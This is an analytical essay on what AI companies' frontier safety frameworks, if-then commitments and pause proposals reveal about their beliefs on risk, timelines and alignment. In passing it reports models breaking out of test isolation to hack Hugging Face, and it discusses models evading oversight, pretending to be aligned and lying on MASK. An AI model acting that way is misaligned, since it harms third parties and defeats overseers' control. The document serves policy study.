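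A model can cross a capability threshold without crossing a risk threshold, or the reverse, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society can defend itself. Two companies might set the same capability threshold even though one thinks such people are rare and the other thinks they are common. If each had to publish the risk it would tolerate and its estimate of the risk from a particular model, readers could see that difference. They could also see whether a company is stricter about biological weapons than about cyberattacks, since it could measure both in expected deaths or dollars. Readers still wouldn't learn when the company expects dangerous models to arrive, because the threshold applies only to the model it is assessing.

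Another advantage, according to Koessler and colleagues, is that if a company names its limit in advance, it will find it harder to decide, after seeing the risk estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

But companies have good reasons to find this difficult. There is little data from past incidents, so the estimates come mostly from modelling and expert judgement. The information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about possible attackers. Even with perfect estimates, somebody would have to decide how much a human life is worth and how much weight future generations should get. Regulators in other fields disagree widely. The yearly chance they accept of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

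Risk thresholds might also lead companies to make less honest estimates. If a company can release its model only when the estimated risk is low enough, it has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty is large enough to make almost any number look plausible. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate separate steps of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. A company could also lower its estimate by choosing a favorable baseline. If each company counts only the risk its model adds to a world that already contains its competitors' expected models, each can be reckless partly because it assumes the others will be.

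For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies, for now, base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them.

Later work has found little movement towards stating risks directly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a risk threshold should be specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework at 10% for expressing its risk tolerance as scenarios with probabilities. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it attached no probabilities to its risk tolerances. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that even when companies link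 their capability thresholds to harmful scenarios, they mostly establish only that the harm is possible.

### The belief that signers do share

Anyone who sincerely signs Karnofsky's example commitment must still share one belief, that a model able to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction would be dangerous without strong protections. A reasonable person could reject this conditional claim. A biologist might think that novices fail because they lack materials or laboratory skill, however good their advice is. Karnofsky himself says that tight enough controls on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, could make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert help. So the signer is also saying that today's controls are not enough.

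If-then commitments were partly meant to get companies to take a position on such claims. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter said the core question for a developer is which specific capabilities would be dangerous. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky listed consensus and common knowledge about AI risks among the original goals, and said he had hoped for more effort to connect capabilities with particular ways of causing harm. If optimists and pessimists both think that a certain kind of model needs a certain safeguard, a regulator could start writing the rule without knowing anyone's timelines.

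How much a reader can learn about signers' beliefs from a commitment depends on its wording. Somebody could dispute "If a model can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, terrorists must not be able to steal it". But "If the risk becomes intolerable, we will reduce it" is close to true by definition, so people can sign it whatever they believe about AI. Stix and Maas had the same worry about agreements that settle on phrases such as "responsible AI development", which can hide disagreements without committing anyone to a concrete policy.

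Signing even the specific version shows only that the signer thinks the model would be at least dangerous enough to justify the safeguard, so A and B could both sign when the safeguard placed little burden on them.

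## What do the companies' published frameworks say about their beliefs?

The companies' published frameworks reveal a fair amount about how each company thinks AI could cause harm, but very little about how likely it thinks that harm is or when it expects dangerous models to arrive. The explanations that some companies print beside their triggers are the most useful evidence, because the triggers and safeguards are usually consistent with several different beliefs.

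Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026. xAI's current framework (2026) took effect on 30 June, and Anthropic (2026) issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and May. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the five. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

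Companies also write these documents for regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. xAI names the same four risks and notes that it follows the European code. But the categories in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. That list is better evidence of what worries OpenAI. Listing harmful manipulation in a document written for regulators is poor evidence that anyone at OpenAI or xAI worries about it.

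### The trigger for cyberattacks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all plan for people using their models in cyberattacks. OpenAI restated its highest trigger in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), when one of its models came close to meeting it.

| Company | Trigger | Safeguards | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal | Isolated testing, restricted network access, stronger protection of model weights, monitoring | Internal work that doesn't yet meet the stricter controls |
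| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Protection of weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals, plus measures against misuse | Release outside the company |
| Meta | The model could substantially contribute to a listed attack, such as finding and exploiting flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find | Tighter access to weights, refusals and monitoring that Meta has tested | Release, and at the critical level further development too |
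| xAI | No stated level | Refusal training, filters, monitoring | Development, release or use, if xAI judges the risk unacceptable |

OpenAI has two levels for cyberattacks, and had already placed earlier models at the lower one, called High. Google DeepMind has only one level. The trigger for OpenAI's upper level looks much harder to reach than Google DeepMind's trigger, but that mostly reflects how the two companies divided up their scales. It doesn't show that OpenAI thinks lesser hacking abilities do little harm.

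Google DeepMind explains why it recommends only a middling level of security for such a model. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal one, but it expects automated defences and changes in society to limit the damage. It therefore thinks stronger security would probably hold back innovation too much to be worthwhile. In the decision model, this means Google DeepMind believes h is moderate and c is high, which nobody could have worked out from the trigger. The recommendation is a minimum, and the company says its actual security is often better, so we can't infer from the recommendation how well Google DeepMind guards its models.

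Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model to outsiders. It can keep using and developing the model internally without those safeguards, provided it judges the weights secure enough. This rule could reflect a belief that criminals can't misuse a model they can't reach, but a company that simply wanted to keep its research moving would write the same rule.

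An incident in the summer of 2026 showed that a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. During OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. Google DeepMind had published its framework in April, so we can't tell from it whether the incident changed anyone's mind there.

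OpenAI's beliefs did change. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a different, still unreleased model, had reached the critical cyber trigger. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls. Constantin reports that by 18 August it had also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI made new monitoring mandatory for training its most capable models, which took roughly 20% more computing. In September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the trigger.

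A company that accepts that 20% presumably thinks that training such a model unmonitored carries a serious conditional risk. But OpenAI had also just had an embarrassing breach, and might have accepted as much to win back trust. Constantin also reports better evidence, which readers could not have found in the Preparedness Framework. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

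xAI's beliefs also changed, and readers can see this by comparing two versions of its framework. In December 2025, xAI (2025) relied on basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks because outside tests had found its models less able at hacking than a human professional. Six months later xAI wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift". Over the same period it removed its published numerical limits. The December version had allowed release only if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, while the June version merely requires the risk to be acceptable. Anyone who looked only at the commitments would have guessed that xAI had become less worried, when on cyberattacks it had become more so. The company may have dropped the numbers because it had lost faith in its tests or because its lawyers preferred a promise that is harder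 to break.

### The trigger for automated AI research

A model that can do AI research could help build its successors faster than people can check them. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all have triggers for this capability, but the triggers measure different things.

| Company | Trigger | Safeguards | Does development stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or risky internal use | Not for lack of a safety case |
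| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | Much stronger security, which Google DeepMind wants the whole industry to adopt, and a safety case | Not for lack of a safety case |
| Meta | The model can do a senior research engineer's work on improving AI, or makes AI progress substantially faster | More analysis, a safety case and tested safeguards | At the critical level, until Meta judges the risk acceptable |
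| Anthropic | AI doubles the overall rate of progress, compared with 2018 to 2024 | Risk Reports, which cover all its deployed models | Only if Anthropic chooses to pause |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Meta and Google DeepMind differ in what they think could go wrong. Meta worries that new abilities will appear faster than its staff can test for them. In explaining its security levels, Google DeepMind focuses on the risk that someone could steal a model and quickly use it to build far more powerful ones, before society could defend itself. Each company might still accept the other's explanation if asked.

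Google DeepMind's acceleration trigger also applies only after AI progress has sped up. Google DeepMind must expect to notice the change in time to respond, or else think that nothing earlier is worth measuring. The company says it watches its own progress because it doesn't expect any other group to try much harder than Google does to speed up AI research, so Google's experience should be a good guide to what a model can do.

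Small changes in wording can greatly change when a company reaches these triggers. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its trigger meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, because readers had pointed out that it could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power, and grows with the square root of each. Doubling researchers' productivity would then speed up progress by only about 41%, and doubling progress would require quadrupling their productivity. Anthropic might prefer the later trigger because it thinks the danger comes from faster AI progress, not from more productive researchers alone. A company that wanted to delay reaching its trigger would make the same choice. Anthropic said the change didn't significantly alter the policy, though people later disputed whether its models had reached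 the trigger.

Meta tries to define "substantially accelerating" with a test that outsiders could run. In each of several fields, its models would have to reach the top of at least two recent benchmarks within about six months of each benchmark's publication. This definition makes Meta's claims easier to check, but we can't infer from it when Meta expects its models to pass the test.

xAI has no trigger for automated research. It may think the idea far-fetched, but the simpler explanation is that its framework follows the European code's list of risks. In December 2025, xAI had at least said it might publish how much of its code its own models write. That sentence is gone from the June version.

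OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a category, and in September 2026 it went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The only trigger is being at the frontier. A company that drops the "if" like this reveals something about q, because it evidently thinks the models it is training are already dangerous enough to need the safeguard.

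Otherwise, the frameworks contain almost nothing about q. None of the triggers comes with a date or a probability. xAI says it estimates the probability and severity of each harm, but its framework contains no estimates. Google DeepMind says it may settle on specific safeguards only when a model reaches a trigger, because nobody can always know in advance what a more advanced model will need. Waiting might also suggest that it expects plenty of warning, but it doesn't give that as its reason. Meta plans to develop safety cases before its models need them, which could reflect a belief that those models are coming soon or ordinary caution about something that takes a long time to write.

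The frameworks also differ in who decides. Meta names its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an unspecified "appropriate governance function", and xAI names nobody. Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on its board, ask for external reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Large companies often avoid naming posts that may not exist in a year, so Google DeepMind's vagueness shouldn't be read as a lack of concern. Still, somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable, and the frameworks mostly leave "acceptable" undefined. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement but criticised its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement.

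### Do the companies expect alignment to be hard?

If a company voluntarily includes a trigger about misalignment, we can infer that it doesn't take alignment for granted, because a company that was sure its models would always share its goals would not need one. It is much harder to infer how difficult the company expects alignment to be.

Google DeepMind has a trigger for models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It rates the harm at this level as significant and reserves "severe" for models that reach its research triggers. Google DeepMind may accept a model at this level if the safeguards work well enough, or if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Somebody who thought a misaligned model could reliably pretend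 to be aligned would be reluctant to allow the second option, because the evidence about the model's tendencies would be worthless. Google DeepMind therefore seems to think that people can sometimes tell an aligned model from one that is pretending, unless it included the option without expecting to use it.

In a footnote, Meta goes further than the other companies. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to direct, modify, contain or shut down a powerful AI system, with no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta assumes that a catastrophe would eventually follow, because it is unrealistic to expect the system to behave as intended forever. Taken literally, this puts h close to 1 after a loss of control. But Meta uses the assumption to justify testing for failures of control instead of listing every harm that might follow, so it may be a convenient simplification rather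 than a considered forecast.

The scores Meta will accept look lenient by comparison. Under its example criteria, a model that can do certain things, such as software tasks that take a professional two hours, must score at least 40% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour. In December 2025, xAI was willing to release a model that was dishonest on MASK slightly less than half the time. A company would be unlikely to accept such scores if it thought that dishonesty on the test predicted a catastrophe. Perhaps Meta and xAI think the test is a poor indicator of real danger, or perhaps they chose thresholds that current models could meet. Meta says its numbers are illustrative and that it will revise them as its methods improve.

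OpenAI's framework discusses misalignment but doesn't track it as a separate category. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but raised the concern that only the cyber category triggered safeguards against misalignment. Perhaps OpenAI thought that a misaligned model would be dangerous mainly if it could hack its way out, a view that the break-in at Hugging Face makes more plausible. It may equally have chosen cyber because hacking skill is far easier to measure than a model's intentions. The post also argued that the framework wasn't much of a commitment, since it generally didn't say how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

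xAI calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", and used the same words in December. This is the closest any of the five companies comes to expressing doubt about the danger. Yet a person who was very worried could agree with every word, since the difficulty of specifying how a smarter system would escape is part of what worries people. xAI also trains its models against deception, which would be an odd use of money if it thought the whole subject was nonsense.

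### What happens if a competitor goes first?

OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the news report *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Under Google DeepMind's milder version, the company may consider other public models' capabilities and safeguards when deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a similar one is already available with few safeguards.

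Anyone who weighs costs against benefits would reason this way, whatever they expect competitors to do. In the decision model, B thought the safeguard was worth 250 once a model reached the trigger. If nine in ten attackers could use a competitor's unprotected model instead, B's safeguard would prevent only a tenth as much harm and would be worth 25. He would still pay 10 for it but no longer 100, even though his beliefs about the danger of the capability haven't changed.

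Such a clause shows only that the company thinks a competitor might release an unprotected model. A lawyer would want the clause just as much if the chance were 5% as if it were 90%. We learn more from the companies' other statements. Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards will protect society only if every relevant organisation adopts them. OpenAI wants AI companies to act together to pace development, with governments changing the incentives and helping to monitor them. It apparently thinks that cooperation is possible but won't last without governments' help.

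Google DeepMind doesn't apply the same reasoning when it decides whether to deploy models that reach its research or misalignment triggers. The difference makes sense because a criminal who already has one unprotected hacking tool gains little from another, while a second misaligned system could cause harm of its own. If this is why Google DeepMind makes this distinction, it thinks of misalignment as a danger that each new model adds to. The distinction doesn't extend to protecting weights from theft. For every kind of trigger, Google DeepMind may decide that its security is adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

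Meta and xAI have no clause of this kind. Meta compares several of its cyberattack scenarios with what attackers could do without frontier AI, so a competitor's reckless release wouldn't make Meta's own model look safer. This could mean Meta is prepared to hold back alone, but a company that can rewrite its framework whenever it likes has little need for an escape clause. xAI has even less need for one, because its current framework doesn't define acceptable risk.

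### Surveys and scores

Several organisations have compared the frameworks systematically, looking for good practice rather than beliefs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies the components that twelve companies' policies share, beginning with capability thresholds. It covers versions from before the 2026 rewrites. One of the twelve companies is Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. Another is Anthropic, whose chief executive takes the loss of control of AI seriously. Huang's view is consistent with having a policy, since Nvidia can still plan for cyberattacks and other harms well short of doomsday. But this is pooling on a large scale, because you can't tell which of these views a company's chief executive holds from the fact that it has published such a policy.

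Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares eight companies' practices with the European code of practice, measure by measure. The comparison is useful for finding what a company has left out, but it is weak evidence of what the company believes, because companies that know about it can fill the gaps by copying the code's language. The academic scoring of frameworks in 2025, which gave one framework 10% for how it expressed its tolerance for risk, requires more revealing information. A company can't raise that score much without publishing probabilities, and readers could learn something from these even if they turned out to be wrong.

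Overall grades are even less helpful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first, partly because it was relatively transparent and had a comparatively established framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

Meta had rewritten its framework that April, and its change log shows why such a rise is weak evidence of what a company believes. Meta made its triggers easier to reach, so a model now counts as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, rather than only if it could "uniquely enable" one. Meta also added loss of control as a risk, named the officials responsible and promised more detailed public reports, all of which a grader might reasonably reward. But it also changed the instruction for its critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".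 Meta may have become more worried about its models and more confident in its safeguards, or it may have had no intention of stopping and decided to say so.

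## Do people who call for action now, without conditions, reveal less about what they believe?

People who call for action now and publish only that recommendation reveal less about their beliefs than people who name a condition. But serious plans usually include reasons, which can matter more than whether the plan has a trigger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI immediately, and its proposal reveals more about its authors' beliefs than several plans with triggers do. People also tend to reveal their beliefs when asked about timing, as happened in an argument between two people who know if-then commitments well.

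### Habryka and Karnofsky argue about when to stop

In February 2026 Karnofsky published a post on version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that if-then commitments were dead.

Habryka said that around 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between two approaches. He and others wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and should be slowed directly, above all by limiting the computing power companies could use for training. Others preferred to ask for conditional promises, which people who didn't yet believe in the danger might accept. By his account, the second approach failed ("There are no ifs, there are also no thens"), although most of the money and talent went to it.

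That claim now looks too strong, because six months later OpenAI's cyber trigger led it to pause some of its work on Astra. Habryka also said he had seen no workable proposal for writing a capability test into law. Karnofsky disagreed. He thought California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice both had much in common with company scaling policies. But Habryka considered the EU's AI Act closer to direct regulation, because it imposes duties on developers as soon as it takes effect.

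Someone who had read only this much could wrongly guess that Habryka thought the models of early 2026 were already too dangerous. Karnofsky suggested that Habryka might instead think 2023 was the right time to pause because a pause was politically possible then. Habryka replied that he had never thought a sudden pause in 2023 was feasible. He also didn't think a short pause at any time in the last few years would have been useful on its own, since its main value would have been to make later pauses more likely.

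He said that he would ideally, and probably, halt progress at roughly the level he expected AI to reach in early 2027, about a year after he was writing. He wanted to stop "as soon as possible" because the world was nowhere near able to coordinate a global pause within that year.

In the decision model, this is the case where a safeguard takes longer to build than the warning allows. If an international agreement takes three years to negotiate and AI will reach the level that calls for a halt in one year, negotiators should have started two years ago, and the best they can do now is start today. Somebody who thought that existing models could already cause a catastrophe would also say "as soon as possible". Habryka's answer about the ideal time distinguishes him from that person in a way that his recommendation didn't.

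He also revealed two other beliefs. Two years earlier, he would have predicted that AI would need more than three years to reach that level, so progress had been somewhat faster than he expected. He also thought political support for slowing AI was about where he had expected, or slightly better. Karnofsky thought it was well short of what many people, including himself, had hoped for, so the two may have disagreed less about the state of politics than about what they had expected.

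Karnofsky also revealed some of his own beliefs when he said that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at around the point where Anthropic's original policy implied a pause. He said the earlier pause would have prevented almost no catastrophic risk, while losing many opportunities for useful alignment research and for the world to learn about AI risk. He must therefore think that the models developed in between posed almost no catastrophic risk and that researchers learned a lot from having them. Nobody could have inferred the second belief from a late trigger, since a company might choose a late trigger just to protect its sales.

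Habryka and Karnofsky may therefore hardly disagree about how dangerous the models of 2023 were. Habryka still thinks humanity would have been better off pausing then, because it would now be in a much better position to pause again. Karnofsky sees almost no such benefit. They disagree about how political institutions learn, and neither "pause now" nor "pause if" describes that disagreement well.

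Neither of them said how likely he thought a catastrophe was. Habryka's condition also wouldn't work as a trigger, because he described a level of capability by a date in his own forecast, and nobody else can test a model for that. The condition is still good evidence of what he believed.

### Five plans with and without triggers

Published plans can go into more detail than comments. In late 2024 the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a conditional AI safety treaty. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Karnofsky published his list of tripwires at about the same time.

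The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development. Plan A combines unconditional and conditional action. The governments act as soon as they can, while companies keep slowly building more capable systems but have to make the case that each step is safe.

Two other plans would take effect without a trigger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large-scale training and dangerous AI research. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, describes a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development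 until a new federal agency had rules in place.

| Plan | When dangerous AI could arrive | How hard alignment is | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | Perhaps within a few years, and sooner after another breakthrough | Progress is much slower than in AI itself, and success might not be enough | The United States and China have an interest in checking each other |
| Karnofsky's tripwires | Each capability "might emerge relatively soon" | It isn't clear how or when anyone will reliably prevent or detect AI with dangerous goals | International coordination could be important once AI automates AI research |
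| AI 2040 Plan A | Superintelligence in 2030 unless governments act | Researchers work on it for a cautious decade | A verified deal between the United States and China |
| MIRI's agreement | Hard to predict, but possibly within a few years | Probably very hard, so a halt might last decades | It has to cover the whole world, and the political will doesn't exist yet |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No date | No estimate | The United States pauses first and seeks agreements abroad |

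The conditional treaty's trigger is not very informative, because the proposal leaves government AI safety institutes to decide how close is too close. Its exception is more revealing. A company could still build a more general system if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year (one in 50,000), a figure taken from nuclear reactors. This shows how little risk the proposal's authors would tolerate. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to state that tolerance separately from their capability thresholds.

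The Existential Risk Observatory also wrote that all AI at the time was far below the dangerous level, so readers can tell that it didn't consider the models of 2024 an emergency. But it acknowledged that many people found an immediate global pause politically unpalatable. An organisation that privately wanted such a pause might propose a conditional treaty as the best it could get, and the condition would then be evidence of what it thought governments would accept.

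Karnofsky lists six capabilities: advising a novice on chemical or biological weapons, helping states develop more advanced weapons of that kind, bringing a middling state's hackers up to the level of the best intelligence services, finding software flaws much faster, making professional persuasion far cheaper, and automating or greatly speeding up AI research. His notes show that he doesn't find all six about equally worrying, though the list alone would suggest he does. He thinks a biological attack could plausibly do trillions of dollars of damage, and he says the case for very high damage is probably weaker for the two cyber capabilities. He calls the gravest risks from automated AI research speculative and highly debatable, though the stakes could be extreme.

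One of Karnofsky's criteria was that a capability might emerge fairly soon, so its inclusion on his list is weak evidence about q, the chance that it arrives. A capability's absence is even weaker evidence, since he left some out because another tripwire would give early warning of them. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, which is relevant to inferring his beliefs from where he put the tripwires.

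### How long a delay, and why

AI 2040 gives the clearest statement about timelines. It puts superintelligence in 2030 if the two governments don't act and in 2040 if they do. These are scenario dates without probabilities, and the AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. But the 2030 date fits what its authors say elsewhere. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, argued in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that superintelligence is probably only a few years away and that none of the default paths to it are safe. Lifland, who called in December for a pause as soon as possible, is another of the six authors named in *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, so readers have much more evidence of what he expects than his call for a pause.

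The reason the delay lasts about ten years is harder to work out. Thomas Larsen, another author, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the world spends that decade solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. An author would choose such a delay if they thought alignment needed ten years of work, or if they thought it needed thirty but expected any treaty to collapse after ten. One commenter on the scenario thought its authors did expect the treaty to collapse eventually.

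Discussion among people close to the project suggests that the delay isn't a precise measure of their views on alignment. The scenario also sketches a longer stop, called Plan S. A co-author, replying to comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Somebody who had worked on the scenario for months preferred either a version of Plan S, meant to gain more than 25 years, or tight limits on the supply of computing power, which might gain 15 to 30. A third person favoured a longer delay to allow time to enhance human intelligence, and suspected that the underlying disagreement was about how hard alignment is.

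A largely favourable review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, said that the pace of AI progress should change as evidence about the difficulty of alignment improves. If the plan made its delay conditional, by stating which results would extend it from ten years to twenty, readers could tell how much of the ten years reflects the difficulty of alignment and how much reflects politics.

### An immediate halt with published reasons

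MIRI's proposal shows how much authors can reveal about their beliefs without setting a trigger. Its agreement would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can already download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody would be allowed to train another model at that scale. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using today's models, though someone who saw only the limit would probably conclude that they consider DeepSeek-R1 dangerous. They set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep increasing what a given amount of computing can achieve.

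They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. The agreement therefore also restricts research, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. A reader who doubts the estimate knows to question the research restrictions.

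Scher and colleagues also explain why they wouldn't wait and pause later, as a supporter of if-then commitments might suggest. They argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which is much more invasive. Waiting would also let more chips spread around the world and give states time to build secret facilities. Their main objection to triggers is therefore a belief about how good the tests and monitoring would be, and people who sign an if-then commitment seldom have to disclose their own beliefs about this.

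The authors estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries made a deal without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They think governments would act if leaders understood the danger, but concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025.

The halt also has conditions for ending, which might include an alignment field with a record of solving its problems over several years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Readers can learn as much about someone's beliefs from an exit condition as from a trigger. Someone who asks for years of evidence doesn't expect alignment to be easy, and they would have no reason to describe success if they thought it was impossible.

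However, Scher and colleagues never give their own probability of extinction in the plan. They say that many experts put it at around 10% and argue that even this would justify a halt. They add that people who don't worry about misalignment may support a halt because of unemployment or misuse. This approach is sensible for building a broad coalition, but it leads to pooling, since someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at 95% could both sign.

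The companies' promise in Seoul has a condition, but each company decides what it means. Although MIRI's plan has no trigger, readers can learn what MIRI thinks about the tests, the pace of research and China, and can argue with any of it. A condition helps readers most when the author hasn't otherwise explained their reasoning. If they have, adding one may not reveal much more.

### A ban whose trigger has already been met

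The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act superficially resembles an if-then commitment. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the bill lists six such characteristics, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

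But when the sponsors announced the bill, they claimed that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". As Reason points out, that would make the best current systems illegal. If the sponsors mean what they said, their condition is already met and the bill is a call to act now. They may instead have drafted the list broadly so that the new agency could decide which systems it covers. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, which fits the second reading slightly better.

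The bill reveals less about its sponsors' beliefs on alignment than MIRI's plan reveals about MIRI's. It would ban superintelligence permanently and doesn't describe what evidence would justify lifting the ban. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, could believe that nobody will ever be able to control such a system, or that nobody should build one even if they can control it. They expect the agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. That suggests some confidence that engineers can remove them, although this may just be the usual way to assign a regulator's duties.

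The bill is clearer about cooperation. It tells the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause wouldn't wait for them. Roll Call reports that Casar knew some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to this. The sponsors must think a pause at home is worthwhile even if China carries on, at least for a while. Amodei and MIRI doubt that, though Amodei wants to keep building and MIRI wants everyone to stop.

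Supporters of the bill hold a wide range of beliefs. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two who work at AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the most likely outcome on the current path is an existential catastrophe. Their names alone would not have shown this difference, but both added a sentence about their views.

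### What if the old conditions have already come true?

Some people who want a pause now use the logic of if-then commitments to argue against waiting any longer for a trigger. They propose retroactive commitments, which means doing today what you would have promised if you had written down your conditions a few years ago. Someone writing in 2020, they say, might have promised to pause if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done such things, or come close. Because nobody is sure which safeguards would be appropriate, they think companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on some and the companies put them in place.

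The obvious weakness is that hardly anyone wrote such conditions down in 2020. People who reconstruct them now know what AI models have done since, so they can easily pick the ones that came true. But many people probably would have found a deceptive AI alarming in 2020, and most of them aren't calling for a pause today. Either they have learned something since then, or they changed their conditions because they didn't like what those conditions required.

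Moving a trigger can be reasonable. Suppose that in 2020 Fay would have promised to pause if an AI pretended to be aligned. She expected half of such AIs to also be able to escape human control. She put the chance of catastrophe at 20% for an AI that could do both and at zero for one that could only pretend, so her overall estimate for an AI that pretended to be aligned was 10%. The first such AI turns out to be far too weak to escape. Fay now thinks it is harmless and moves her trigger to an AI that can do both.

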